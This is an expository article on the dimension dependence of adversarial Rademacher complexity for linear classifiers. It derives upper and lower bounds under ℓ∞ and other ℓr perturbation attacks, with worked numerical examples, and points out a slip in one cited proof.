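# Dimension dependence of adversarial Rademacher complexity for linear classifiers

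## Linear classifiers, worst-case perturbations and Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. Statistical learning theory uses it to bound the gap between a classifier's error on its training data and its error on new data. If nothing in the class can fit random labels, a good fit to the real labels is unlikely to be luck. Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the same measure for classifiers whose inputs an attacker may alter slightly. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) proves matching upper and lower bounds on it for linear classifiers. The attack adds a term that usually grows with the number of input features.

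Yin and colleagues were motivated by a neural network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures (small colour photographs), which reached about 96% accuracy under attack on its training pictures but only 47% on test pictures. The difference between error under attack on test data and on training data is called the robust generalization gap, and here it was much larger than the gap without an attack. Linear classifiers are a good setting for studying why the gap is larger under attack, because one can work out the attacker's best move exactly.

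### Norms and their duals

A linear classifier with weights w = (w_1, …, w_d) takes an input x with d features and returns the sign of ⟨w,x⟩ = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d. The true label y is +1 or −1, so the score y⟨w,x⟩ is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

The theory needs some way to say how large w is, and there are many. For p ≥ 1 the ℓp norm is

‖w‖_p = (|w_1|^p + … + |w_d|^p)^(1/p),

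and the ℓ∞ norm, the limit for large p, is the largest absolute coordinate. The vector (3, −4) has ℓ1 norm 7, ℓ2 norm 5 and ℓ∞ norm 4. With two coordinates the choice hardly matters. With many it does: a vector with d coordinates of size 1/√d has ℓ2 norm 1 but ℓ1 norm √d, which is 100 for 10,000 features, while a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere has norm 1 on every scale.

Each exponent p has a dual exponent q, fixed by 1/p + 1/q = 1. So 2 is its own dual, and 1 and ∞ are dual to each other. Hölder's inequality ties the pair together:

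|⟨w,x⟩| ≤ ‖w‖_p‖x‖_q.

For every u, some w attains equality in Hölder's inequality, so the largest value of ⟨w,u⟩ over all weights with ‖w‖_p ≤ W is exactly W‖u‖_q. For example, let u = (3, −4). Under an ℓ1 constraint, the best w puts all the weight on the coordinate that is larger in absolute value, so w = (0, −W) gives 4W. Under an ℓ∞ constraint, every weight can be as large as W in absolute value, so w = (W, −W) gives 7W. The same result determines how much an attacker can change a linear classifier's output and how well linear classifiers can fit random signs.

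### The attacker's best move

An ℓ∞ attack of size ε replaces x by an input x′ in which no coordinate has moved by more than ε. The attacker knows w and wants the lowest possible score. Suppose first that y = +1. The score is a sum of separate terms w_jx′_j, and each x′_j has its own interval, from x_j − ε to x_j + ε, so the attacker can deal with the coordinates one at a time. Where w_j is positive the best choice is x_j − ε, and where it is negative, x_j + ε. Either way the term drops by ε|w_j|. With y = −1 all the moves reverse and the damage is the same. Summing over coordinates, as Yin and colleagues do, gives the robust score, the lowest score that the attacker can force:

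robust score = y⟨w,x⟩ − ε‖w‖_1.

With w = (3, −4), x = (2, 1) and y = +1, the score is 6 − 4 = 2. An attack of size 0.1 lowers it to 1.3. An attack of size 0.3 moves the input to (1.7, 1.3), where the score is −0.1 and the classifier is wrong.

The penalty ε‖w‖_1 depends only on the weights w, so it is the same for every example (x, y).

Limiting the attack in a different norm changes which norm of w appears in the penalty. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, consider attacks x′ = x + δ in which the ℓr norm of δ is at most ε. By Hölder's inequality, y⟨w,δ⟩ is at least −ε‖w‖_r*, where r* is the dual exponent of r, and some δ attains this bound. The robust score is therefore y⟨w,x⟩ − ε‖w‖_r*, and setting r = ∞ recovers the ℓ1 penalty. In the example, an ℓ2 attack of size 0.3 lowers the score by at most 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.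 This leaves a robust score of 0.5, so the classifier still classifies the point correctly.

### Fitting random signs

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) motivates Rademacher complexity with a thought experiment about how misleading an error rate on n examples can be. We split the examples at random into two halves and compare a classifier's error rates on them. The difference is 2/n times a sum in which each mistake gets a random sign, +1 if its example fell in the first half and −1 if it fell in the second. This sum is usually small for a classifier fixed in advance. But a learning algorithm picks its classifier after looking at the data, so it is safer to track the largest sum that any classifier in the class could produce.

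Let σ_1, …, σ_n be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F of functions on a sample S = (z_1, …, z_n) is

R_S(F) = (1/n) · E[ sup over f in F of σ_1f(z_1) + … + σ_nf(z_n) ],

where the expectation E runs over the signs and "sup" means the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound). The sample stays fixed, so anyone with the data can compute this number.

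For linear classifiers with ‖w‖_p ≤ W the functions are the scores y⟨w,x⟩, and the supremum has a closed form. The labels drop out first: y_i is a fixed +1 or −1, and σ_iy_i is just another fair coin flip. Next, the sum of the σ_i⟨w,x_i⟩ equals ⟨w, Σσ_ix_i⟩, a single inner product. By duality its largest value is W‖Σσ_ix_i‖_q. The standard Rademacher complexity, meaning the one without an attack, is therefore

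R_S = (W/n) · E‖Σσ_ix_i‖_q.

Randomly adding or subtracting each data point gives a random walk that starts at the origin. The complexity is W/n times the walk's average final distance from the origin, measured in the dual norm.

A sample of two examples, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (1, 1), has four sign patterns, few enough to work through by hand.

| Signs | Σσ_ix_i | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
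| +, + | (2, 1) | √5 | 2 |
| +, − | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| −, + | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| −, − | (−2, −1) | √5 | 2 |

For p = 2, the relevant column is the ℓ2 norm, which averages about 1.62. Multiplying by W/2 gives a complexity of 0.81W. For p = 1, the dual norm is ℓ∞, which averages 1.5, so the complexity is 0.75W. If both examples had been (1, 0), the complexity would be 0.5W for every p, because ⟨w,x⟩ would take the same value on both and could not match opposite signs.

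### From scores to error rates

Rademacher complexity is useful because of a theorem about error rates, and getting there from scores requires a loss function. The convenient one is the ramp loss φ_γ. It equals 1 for scores at or below 0, equals 0 for scores of at least γ, and falls in a straight line between. The ramp loss is never smaller than the 0-or-1 count of mistakes, so an upper bound on the expected ramp loss also bounds the error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples, every w with ‖w‖_p ≤ W satisfies

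error rate on new data ≤ average ramp loss on the training data + (2/γ) · R_S + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

Bandeira and colleagues prove it by bounding the largest gap, over the whole class, between true and training loss. Replacing one training example changes that gap by at most 1/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality the gap stays close to its average. To bound the average, they use a second, imaginary sample of n examples in place of the true distribution. Swapping the two examples in a pair, one from each sample, leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they can attach a random sign to each pair. Each sample then contributes one Rademacher complexity, which gives the factor 2.

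This argument, however, gives the complexity of the losses rather than the scores. The contraction inequality, also known as Talagrand's lemma, relates the two. If a function φ never changes by more than L times the change in its input, then applying φ to every score multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most L. The ramp loss has slope at most 1/γ, which explains the 1/γ in the bound. The inequality holds for a single example because the complexity of the losses is half the largest difference φ(s) − φ(t) between two achievable losses, which is at most L times half the largest difference between two achievable scores. For n examples, the proof removes φ from one example at a time.

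The ramp loss φ_γ never increases with the score, so the attacker maximizes the loss by minimizing the score. The loss under attack is therefore φ_γ of the robust score, and it still lies between 0 and 1. As Yin and colleagues note, the generalization theorem then applies with robust scores in place of the ordinary ones throughout.

The contraction inequality bounds the Rademacher complexity of the losses in terms of that of the scores, but not the reverse. Losses between 0 and 1 have a Rademacher complexity of at most 1/2, because the largest possible value comes from losses that equal 1 wherever the sign is + and 0 wherever it is −, and on average half the signs are +. The complexity of the scores has no such limit, and in the two-example sample with p = 2 it is 81 when W = 100.

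Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, quote a converse to the generalization theorem. For a symmetric family of functions with values between −1 and 1, the expected largest gap between true and sample averages is at least half of the family's Rademacher complexity minus 1/√n. A family of bounded losses with high complexity therefore contains classifiers whose training error is a poor estimate of their true error, though a training algorithm need not pick one of them. A lower bound on the complexity of the scores does not by itself imply this, because the complexity may not stay high once a bounded loss is applied.

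### The standard bounds, and where d hides in them

How large is (W/n) · E‖Σσ_ix_i‖_q for realistic data? The case p = 2 is the cleanest. The average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length. Expanding the square of ‖Σσ_ix_i‖_2 gives terms σ_iσ_j⟨x_i,x_j⟩, and for i ≠ j these average to zero, since the signs are independent. Only the n terms ‖x_i‖_2² remain. If every example has ‖x_i‖_2 ≤ B, their sum is at most nB², and

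R_S ≤ WB/√n.

With W = B = 1, a ramp of width γ = 0.1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the complexity term in the generalization bound is 0.2 and the last term is about 0.04. A classifier with zero ramp loss on its training data then has an error rate of at most about 24% on new data. This guarantee is not tight, but it does not depend on the number of features. Bandeira and colleagues extend the bound to kernel methods, which can use infinitely many features.

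For p = 1 the dual norm picks out the largest coordinate of Σσ_ix_i. If no feature exceeds B in absolute value, each coordinate is a random walk of n steps no longer than B, and typically ends within a few multiples of B√n of zero. The largest of d such walks, counting both directions, is the largest of 2d random sums, and by Massart's lemma its average is at most B√n · √(2 log(2d)). This gives the bound in Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*:

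R_S ≤ WB · √(2 log(2d)/n).

The logarithmic factor grows slowly, with √(2 log(2d)) rising only from 3.9 to 5.4 as the number of features goes from a thousand to a million. A sharper proof cannot remove it, as an example from Awasthi and colleagues' note on linear hypothesis sets shows. In the example, n examples have d = 2^n features, one for each possible pattern of n signs. Whatever the random signs are, some feature matches them perfectly, so the ℓ1 classifier puts its whole budget on that feature and the complexity is W for every n. Awasthi and colleagues add that so many features per example would be unrealistic in most applications.

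For exponents strictly between 1 and 2, Kakade and colleagues give the bound WB√((q−1)/n) when ‖x_i‖_q ≤ B, again without d. They remark that only their ℓ1 bound depends explicitly on the dimension. The note by Awasthi and colleagues sharpens this result and covers every p. Let N be the number obtained by taking the ℓ2 norm of each feature's n values across the sample, and then the ℓq norm of the d resulting numbers. The complexity is at least WN/(√2·n) for every p. It is at most WN/n for p ≥ 2. For 1 < p < 2, the upper bound is WN/n times a constant of roughly √(q/e), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. At p = 1, the factor is √(2 log(2d)) instead. In the two-example sample with p = 2, N is √3, which gives bounds of 0.61W and 0.87W, and the true complexity is 0.81W.

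The standard complexity has no explicit dimension dependence, as Yin and colleagues write, but it can depend on d implicitly. The exact formula contains W, n and the data, and d enters only through the data. For example, if every feature is +1 or −1, then ‖x_i‖_2 = √d and the p = 2 bound is W√(d/n). For p > 2, even capping the norm of each example does not fully remove d from the bound. If ‖x_i‖_q ≤ B, the general bound in Awasthi and colleagues' note has an extra factor of min(n, d)^(1/q − 1/2).

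The generalization bound depends on the ratio W/γ, so the norm of w alone does not determine how hard a function is to learn, although *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes it as tempting to conclude that low-norm functions are easy to learn and high-norm functions hard. Doubling w doubles its norm and every score without changing any prediction, and a ramp twice as wide then gives the same training loss.

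What the formula does guarantee is that features which carry nothing cost nothing. Append a thousand features that are zero in every example, and Σσ_ix_i gains a thousand zeros, its norm stays put, and the standard complexity is unchanged for every p. An attacker can still move those features by ε like any others, and the robust score charges ε|w_j| for each of them. Putting robust scores in place of scores gives the adversarial Rademacher complexity,

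(1/n) · E[ sup over ‖w‖_p ≤ W of ⟨w, Σσ_iy_ix_i⟩ − ε‖w‖_1 · Σσ_i ].

The attack adds the second term to the standard Rademacher complexity. This term multiplies the ℓ1 norm of the weights by a sum of n random signs, which is as often negative as positive. When the sum is negative, the supremum favours weights with a large ℓ1 norm.

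## Weights bounded in ℓp norm under ℓ∞ attacks

Yin and colleagues bound the adversarial Rademacher complexity from both sides for every p ≥ 1. Write R_S for the standard complexity and R_adv for the adversarial one. Their theorem states that there is a constant c between 0 and 1 such that, for every sample of n examples with d features,

max{R_S, cεWd^(1/q)/√n} ≤ R_adv ≤ R_S + εWd^(1/q)/√n.

The constant is universal: one value of c works for all n, d, p, W and ε, and for all data.

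The lower bound implies that an attack never makes the complexity smaller, and that R_adv must eventually grow with d unless p = 1. The factor d^(1/q) is √d for p = 2 and d for p = ∞. For p = 1, the dual exponent q is infinite and the factor is 1, so the term cεWd^(1/q)/√n does not depend on d. This term never depends on the inputs, so it bounds R_adv from below for every sample. The standard complexity has no such lower bound, since it is zero when every input is zero.

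The bounds are tight up to a constant factor. The larger of two non-negative numbers is at least half their sum, so the lower bound is at least c/2 times the upper bound. A better proof could improve the constants, but it could not replace d^(1/q) with a smaller power of d. In this sense, Yin and colleagues call the dimension dependence unavoidable for p > 1. Their lower bound applies to the robust scores before any loss function is applied.

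### Where the factor d^(1/q) comes from

An ℓ∞ attack lowers every score by ε‖w‖_1, but the constraint limits ‖w‖_p. The dimension enters when we convert one norm into the other.

The ℓ1 norm of w is the inner product of w with a vector of signs, +1 where w_j is positive and −1 where it is negative. That vector has d entries of size 1, so its ℓq norm is d^(1/q). Hölder's inequality then gives

‖w‖_1 ≤ d^(1/q)‖w‖_p.

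Weights of equal size attain this bound. If every weight is W/d^(1/p), then ‖w‖_p = W, and the ℓ1 norm is d · W/d^(1/p) = Wd^(1/q), because 1 − 1/p = 1/q. The vector of 10,000 equal weights in the introduction has ℓ2 norm 1 and ℓ1 norm 100, so an attacker who moves each feature by 0.01 can change the score by 1, which is the largest score an input of ℓ2 norm 1 can have.

When p = 1, the constraint bounds the ℓ1 norm of the weights directly, so the attacker can lower a score by at most εW, no matter how many features the weights are spread over.

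### The upper bound

Two abbreviations keep the proof short. Let u = Σσ_iy_ix_i, a vector with d coordinates, and let v = εΣσ_i, a single number. The adversarial complexity is then

(A) R_adv = (1/n) · E[ sup over ‖w‖_p ≤ W of ⟨w,u⟩ − v‖w‖_1 ].

Only u depends on the data, while v depends on ε and the imbalance between plus and minus among the random signs. With 1,000 fair signs, the counts of pluses and minuses differ by about 25 on average, so |v| is typically around 25ε.

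The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the supremum in (A) is at most the supremum of the part with ⟨w,u⟩ plus the supremum of the part with −v‖w‖_1. The part with ⟨w,u⟩ gives the standard complexity R_S, because the labels do not affect it.

That leaves the largest value of −v‖w‖_1. When v is positive, the term is a penalty, and the best choice is w = 0, which gives 0. When v is negative, the term is a reward, and the best choice is the largest possible ℓ1 norm, which gives |v| · Wd^(1/q). Because v has a symmetric distribution, the reward arises in half of the average, and the total is

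T = εWd^(1/q) · E|Σσ_i| / (2n).

So R_adv ≤ R_S + T. The number T is the exact form of the dimension term.

T is exactly the Rademacher complexity of the class of constant functions that assign the same number −a to every example, with a between 0 and εWd^(1/q). A constant function fits random signs very weakly, because it can only exploit the difference between the number of +1s and the number of −1s. T is still large in high dimension because a can be as large as εWd^(1/q).

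### The lower bound

Splitting a supremum gives only an upper bound, so Awasthi and colleagues prove the lower bound by rewriting (A) in two other ways.

Changing every σ_i to −σ_i turns u into −u and v into −v. All sign patterns are equally likely, so the expectation does not change:

(B) R_adv = (1/n) · E[ sup of −⟨w,u⟩ + v‖w‖_1 ].

The constraint allows −w whenever it allows w, and both have the same ℓ1 norm. Replacing w by −w in (B) gives

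(C) R_adv = (1/n) · E[ sup of ⟨w,u⟩ + v‖w‖_1 ].

We average (A) and (C). The sum of two suprema is at least the supremum of the sum, and the terms −v‖w‖_1 and +v‖w‖_1 cancel in the sum. This leaves (1/n) · E[sup ⟨w,u⟩], so R_adv ≥ R_S.

Averaging (B) and (C) cancels the terms with u instead. What remains is (1/n) · E[sup v‖w‖_1]. This equals T, by the same reasoning as before with the roles of positive and negative v exchanged. Together with the upper bound,

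max{R_S, T} ≤ R_adv ≤ R_S + T.

So R_S + T is at most twice the adversarial complexity R_adv for any data. If all inputs are zero, then R_S = 0 and R_adv = T.

It remains to estimate E|Σσ_i|, the average distance from the origin of a random walk with n steps of length 1. The argument behind the standard bound for p = 2 also gives E|Σσ_i| ≤ √n. Khintchine's inequality supplies the other direction, E|Σσ_i| ≥ √(n/2). Therefore

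εWd^(1/q)/(2√2 · √n) ≤ T ≤ εWd^(1/q)/(2√n).

The theorem therefore holds with c = 1/(2√2), or about 0.35, and the constant in front of the dimension term in the upper bound improves from 1 to 1/2. These are the best constants that hold for every n. With one example, |σ_1| is always 1, which equals √n. With two examples, the signs cancel half the time and otherwise add up to 2 or −2, so the average absolute value of their sum is 1, which equals √(n/2). For large n, the average is close to 0.80√n, so T is close to 0.40εWd^(1/q)/√n.

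### Khim and Loh's version

Khim and Loh (2018) studied the same problem at the same time in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*. They replace each classifier f with a transformed function whose ordinary loss equals the worst loss the attacker can cause for f. For a linear classifier and any loss that falls as the score rises, this amounts to using the robust score, as Yin and colleagues do.

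Their bound uses two separate limits on the weights. Suppose that ‖w‖_2 ≤ W and ‖w‖_1 ≤ M for every classifier in the class, and that ‖x_i‖_2 ≤ B for every example. Under an ℓ∞ attack the bound is

R_adv ≤ WB/√n + εM/(2√n).

This bound already includes the factor 1/2, and d enters only through M, the limit on ‖w‖_1. If we know only that ‖w‖_2 ≤ W, the smallest M that covers every classifier is W√d, and the bound then has the same dimension term as above for p = 2. If the ℓ1 norm is small, the bound is correspondingly small, and we don't need to choose p in advance.

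The two papers describe this shared term differently. Khim and Loh conclude that adversarial perturbations have "somewhat limited effects from the point of view of generalization error", since the attack adds a term of order 1/√n to a bound that already has one. Yin and colleagues stress the unavoidable dimension dependence in their abstract. Both descriptions are accurate, because the rate in n does not change but the constant in front of it can depend on d. Only the lower bound shows whether the dependence on d is real or comes from a loose proof, and Khim and Loh do not give one.

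The bounds also separate the attack's effect on training loss from its effect on complexity. The hinge loss is 1 minus the score when the score is below 1, and zero otherwise. An attack raises the hinge loss on an example by at most ε‖w‖_1, and does not raise it if the robust score is still at least 1. If a classifier's robust score is at least 1 on every training example, the attack adds nothing to its training loss. Its bound still includes the dimension term, because that term depends on the whole class of classifiers rather than on the one that training selects.

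### The exact value

The bounds leave a gap of up to a factor of two, but the supremum in (A) has a closed form. For fixed sizes |w_j|, the signs of the weights affect only ⟨w,u⟩, so each weight should have the same sign as u_j. The quantity to maximize becomes

Σ|w_j| · (|u_j| − v).

If |u_j| is smaller than v, any weight on feature j lowers the total, so the best w_j is zero. Hölder's inequality handles the other features. Write (t)_+ for t when t is positive and 0 otherwise, and apply this to each coordinate. The result is

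R_adv = (W/n) · E‖(|u| − v)_+‖_q.

Without an attack, the formula was (W/n) · E‖u‖_q. When v is positive, the attack shrinks every coordinate of u towards zero by v, stopping at zero, an operation known in statistics as soft thresholding. When v is negative, the attack enlarges every coordinate by |v|. The two effects do not cancel on average, partly because only the shrinking has a limit.

We now apply the formula to the two-example sample from the introduction, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (1, 1), with labels y_1 = +1 and y_2 = −1. We use p = 2 and ε = 0.5.

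| Signs | u | v | Coordinates after the shift | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | (0, −1) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| +, − | (2, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | √5 |
| −, + | (−2, −1) | 0 | (2, 1) | √5 |
| −, − | (0, 1) | −1 | (1, 2) | √5 |

The norms average 1.68, so the adversarial complexity is 0.84W. The standard complexity is 0.81W and T is 0.18W, so by the theorem, the adversarial complexity must be between 0.81W and 0.99W. In this example, it is close to the lower bound.

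Unlike the standard complexity, the adversarial complexity depends on the labels. This is because u contains the products σ_iy_i while v contains only the σ_i, so the labels determine how u and v vary together. If both labels in the example were +1, the complexity would change only slightly, to 0.83W. Neither bound in the theorem depends on the labels.

### A slip in the original proof

The correct closed form is ‖(|u| − v)_+‖_q, but equation (10) in the appendix by Yin and colleagues has ‖u − v·sgn(u)‖_q. The two agree if no |u_j| is smaller than v. When some |u_j| is smaller, equation (10) includes v − |u_j| as a gain, although the best weight for that coordinate is zero.

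The error in Equation (10) comes from replacing ‖w‖_1 with ⟨w, sgn(u)⟩, on the grounds that the best w has the same signs as u. The replacement is valid only for weights with those signs, but the proof then maximizes over all weights. For weights with the opposite signs, the penalty becomes negative and increases the objective. With one feature, u = 0.5, v = 1 and W = 1, the quantity to maximize is 0.5w − |w|, which has a maximum of 0 at w = 0. Equation (10) gives 0.5, which corresponds to w = −1, where the true value is −1.5.

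This problem can occur even in a sample of one example. Let x = 0.5 with label +1, ε = 1 and W = 1. If the random sign is +, the supremum is 0. If it is −, the supremum is 1.5. The adversarial complexity is the average of these, 0.75, while equation (10) gives 1.

The theorem is still correct as stated. The value given by equation (10) is never too small, provided that sgn(0) counts as +1 or −1, so the upper bound they derive from it is valid. Their lower bound does not follow from an overestimate, but the argument with (A), (B) and (C) proves it without equation (10). Only the constant is wrong. Their steps would give c = 1/√2, or about 0.71, but a large sample of all-zero inputs rules that out, because R_adv is then about 0.40εWd^(1/q)/√n. This does not affect the theorem, which asserts only that some universal c exists.

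### A numerical example

Suppose p = 2, and there are n = 1,000 examples with ‖x_i‖_2 ≤ 1, a weight bound of W = 1, and an attack of size ε = 0.1. The standard complexity is at most 1/√1000, or about 0.032, for any number of features d. The dimension term is at most 0.1 · √d/(2√1000).

The dimension term exceeds the standard bound when d is above 400. With 784 features, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, √d is 28 and the term is at most 0.044, so the attack can more than double the bound. With 78,400 features, √d is 280 and the term is at most 0.44, about fourteen times the standard bound.

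The table gives the largest possible dimension term for several constraints.

| Constraint | d^(1/q) | 784 features | 78,400 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| p = 4/3 | d^(1/4) | 0.0084 | 0.026 |
| p = 2 | √d | 0.044 | 0.44 |
| p = ∞ | d | 1.2 | 124 |

The rows compare classes of different sizes. Weights with ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1 form a small subset of those with ‖w‖_2 ≤ 1, which form a small subset of those with ‖w‖_∞ ≤ 1. The small dimension term is useful only if some classifier in the p = 1 class fits the data well.

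The lower bound confirms that the adversarial complexity grows with dimension. For p = 2 and 78,400 features, T is at least 0.31 by Khintchine's inequality, so the adversarial complexity is at least 0.31 for every sample, ten times the largest possible standard complexity. To keep the dimension term constant as d grows, n has to grow in proportion to d^(2/q), which is d when p = 2.

Multiplying these figures by 2/γ, where γ is the width of the ramp loss, converts them to error rates. No score exceeds 1 here, so there is no reason to use a ramp wider than 1. Even with γ = 1, a dimension term of 0.44 adds 0.89 to the bound on the error rate under attack, which makes the guarantee nearly vacuous. With 784 features, the dimension term adds 0.09.

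For dense data, the exact formula gives sharper values than the upper bounds. Suppose that each feature is 1/√d times an independent random sign, so that each example has ℓ2 norm 1. If we approximate the sums of random signs by normal distributions, R_adv is about 0.053 for 784 features and 0.37 for 78,400, while the upper bounds are 0.076 and 0.47.

Equation (10) gives about 0.078 for the same data with 784 features, which is above the upper bound, so the error also occurs outside contrived cases. Each feature has size 1/28, or about 0.036, well below ε = 0.1, so v exceeds most of the |u_j| in a large share of the sign patterns.

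All these comparisons hold the ℓ2 norm of the examples fixed while the number of features grows, which keeps the standard bound constant.

### More than two classes

With K classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector w_k for each class and predicts the class with the largest ⟨w_k,x⟩. Suppose ‖w_k‖_p ≤ W for every k. The margin of the correct class y over another class k is ⟨w_y − w_k, x⟩, and an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can lower it by up to ε‖w_y − w_k‖_1. The classifier still predicts y if every margin stays positive.

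Yin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error rate under attack for this setting. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds for all such classifiers at once, and it has the form

error under attack ≤ F + 2εWK^(3/2)d^(1/q)/(γ√n) + (4WK/γ) · D + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

Here F is the fraction of training examples on which the attacker can cut the smallest lead to γ or less. D does not depend on the attack. It is the sum, over all K classes, of the average ℓq norm of Σσ_ix_i, divided by n, where Σ runs over the examples of one class and the average is over the random signs σ_i.

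Their theorem has the factor 2WK/γ in front of D, but the steps of their proof give 4WK/γ. The same steps would also double the ε term, but the factor 1/2 from the binary case cancels the doubling, so this term matches the one they state.

The factor K^(3/2) comes from two steps. The loss depends on the strongest competing class, so it is a maximum over K classes. The proof bounds the complexity of this maximum by a sum of K complexities, which gives a factor of K. It then treats the training examples of each class separately. If class k has n_k examples, its random signs contribute a term of order √n_k, and these terms add up to at most √(Kn), which gives the remaining √K.

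For ten classes, K^(3/2) is about 32. With n = 1,000, d = 784, p = 2, ε = 0.1 and W = γ = 1, the term due to the attack is 5.6, which makes the bound useless because an error rate is at most 1. The term drops below 1 only after about 31,000 examples.

There is no matching lower bound, so this dependence may not reflect the real difficulty of the problem. Yin and colleagues claim the dimension dependence only for their upper bound. The case K = 2 suggests that the factors of K are too large. A two-class classifier depends only on w_1 − w_2, whose ℓp norm is at most 2W, so the binary theorem applies with 2W in place of W. It gives an attack term of 2εWd^(1/q)/(γ√n), and the multi-class bound is larger by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8.

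The case ε = 0 supports the same conclusion, because the multi-class bound for attacked data does not reduce to the standard multi-class bound that Yin and colleagues quote. With p = 2, inputs of equal length and classes of equal size, it is larger by a factor of about √K. So at least this factor of √K comes from the method of proof rather than the attack.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the sum over classes by counting how many weight matrices are needed to approximate every allowed weight matrix. The number of classes then affects the bound only through the size and norm of the last weight matrix. However, for a single linear layer under ℓ∞ attacks, their bound grows in proportion to d, while the bound of Yin and colleagues for p = 2 grows with √d.

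Yin et al. and Xiao et al. both derive lower bounds for neural networks by reducing the problem to a class of linear classifiers and reusing the linear result.

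## Attacks measured in other norms

In an ℓ∞ attack, the attacker may move every feature by the full ε, however many features there are. Other norms make the attacker share a budget among the features, and the dimension then often drops out. Awasthi and colleagues prove the general result. For an attack of size ε in ℓr norm, let

m = max(d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1).

Then, for every sample,

max{R_S, εWm/(2√2 · √n)} ≤ R_adv ≤ R_S + εWm/(2√n).

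Setting r = ∞ makes the exponent 1 − 1/p = 1/q, which recovers the bounds for ℓ∞ attacks.

The penalty is now ε‖w‖_r*, so ‖w‖_r* replaces ‖w‖_1 in (A), (B) and (C). Splitting the supremum, flipping the signs and estimating E|Σσ_i| all work as before, because they require only that w and −w have the same penalty and that w = 0 has none. The only new step is to find the largest possible value of ‖w‖_r* when ‖w‖_p ≤ W.

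### The norm lemma

The answer is Wm. It is enough to show this for W = 1, and there are two cases.

Suppose first that p ≤ r*. If ‖w‖_p ≤ 1, then every |w_j| is at most 1, so |w_j|^r* ≤ |w_j|^p. Summing over j gives Σ|w_j|^r* ≤ Σ|w_j|^p ≤ 1, so ‖w‖_r* ≤ 1. (If r* = ∞, the norm is the largest |w_j|, which is at most 1.) A vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere attains the bound.

Now suppose that p > r*. Hölder's inequality, applied to the numbers |w_j|^r* and a vector of d ones, gives

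Σ|w_j|^r* ≤ (Σ|w_j|^p)^(r*/p) · d^(1 − r*/p).

Taking the r*-th root gives ‖w‖_r* ≤ d^(1/r* − 1/p)‖w‖_p. Since 1/r* = 1 − 1/r, the exponent is 1 − 1/r − 1/p, as in the theorem. Equal weights attain the bound, as they did for ℓ∞ attacks.

So the worst case is a classifier that relies either on one feature or on all of them equally, and m is the larger of the two values. Awasthi and colleagues omit the maximum with 1 when they restate the bounds in their appendix, which makes the upper bound too small whenever the exponent is negative. The version in their main text is correct.

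### When the dimension matters

The table gives the exponent 1 − 1/r − 1/p. When this exponent is zero or negative, m = 1 and the attack's term does not depend on d.

| Weights | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | −1 | −1/2 | 0 |
| p = 2 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| p = ∞ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The dimension matters in only three of the nine cases in the table. In general, it drops out exactly when 1/p + 1/r ≥ 1, or equivalently when p ≤ r*. It never matters under ℓ1 attacks, because the attacker does best by putting the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. Attack norms between those in the table can give intermediate exponents. With p = 2 and an ℓ4 attack, the exponent on the dimension is 1/4, so 784 features give a factor of 5.3, compared with 28 under an ℓ∞ attack.

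The table is symmetric in p and r because the factor m is the largest value of ⟨w,δ⟩ when ‖w‖_p ≤ 1 and ‖δ‖_r ≤ 1, and swapping the two vectors does not change their inner product.

Awasthi and colleagues recommend limiting the weights in an ℓp norm with p between 1 and r*. Within that range, the attack's term is the same for every p, since a vector with a single non-zero weight has the same size in every ℓp norm. But for a given W, a larger p gives a larger class. For example, every w with ‖w‖_1 ≤ W also has ‖w‖_2 ≤ W, but not the other way round. So p = r* gives the largest class that avoids the dimension factor, and a smaller p excludes classifiers without reducing the attack's term, though it may still reduce the standard complexity. Under ℓ∞ attacks, r* = 1, so p = 1 is the only option.

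### ℓ2 weights under ℓ2 attacks

When p = 2 and r = 2, the penalty is ε‖w‖_2, which the constraint limits to εW. In the earlier example with ε = 0.1, the attack's term is at most 0.0016 for any number of features, compared with up to 0.044 for an ℓ∞ attack on 784 features.

These two attacks differ greatly in strength, though. Moving 784 features by 0.1 each produces a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 2.8, while the examples have ℓ2 norm at most 1. An ℓ2 attack of size 2.8 would also have a term of up to 0.044. More generally, εm is the largest ℓq norm that a permitted perturbation can have, where q is the dual exponent of p. For ℓ2 weights, the factor √d under ℓ∞ attacks arises because a fixed change per feature produces a longer perturbation when there are more features.

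For ℓ2 weights under ℓ2 attacks we can also find the complexity exactly. Recall that u = Σσ_iy_ix_i and v = εΣσ_i. Among weights with ‖w‖_2 = a, the largest value of ⟨w,u⟩ − v‖w‖_2 is a(‖u‖_2 − v). The best a is therefore W if ‖u‖_2 exceeds v, and 0 otherwise. Since v is zero on average, this gives

R_adv = R_S + (W/n) · E(v − ‖u‖_2)_+.

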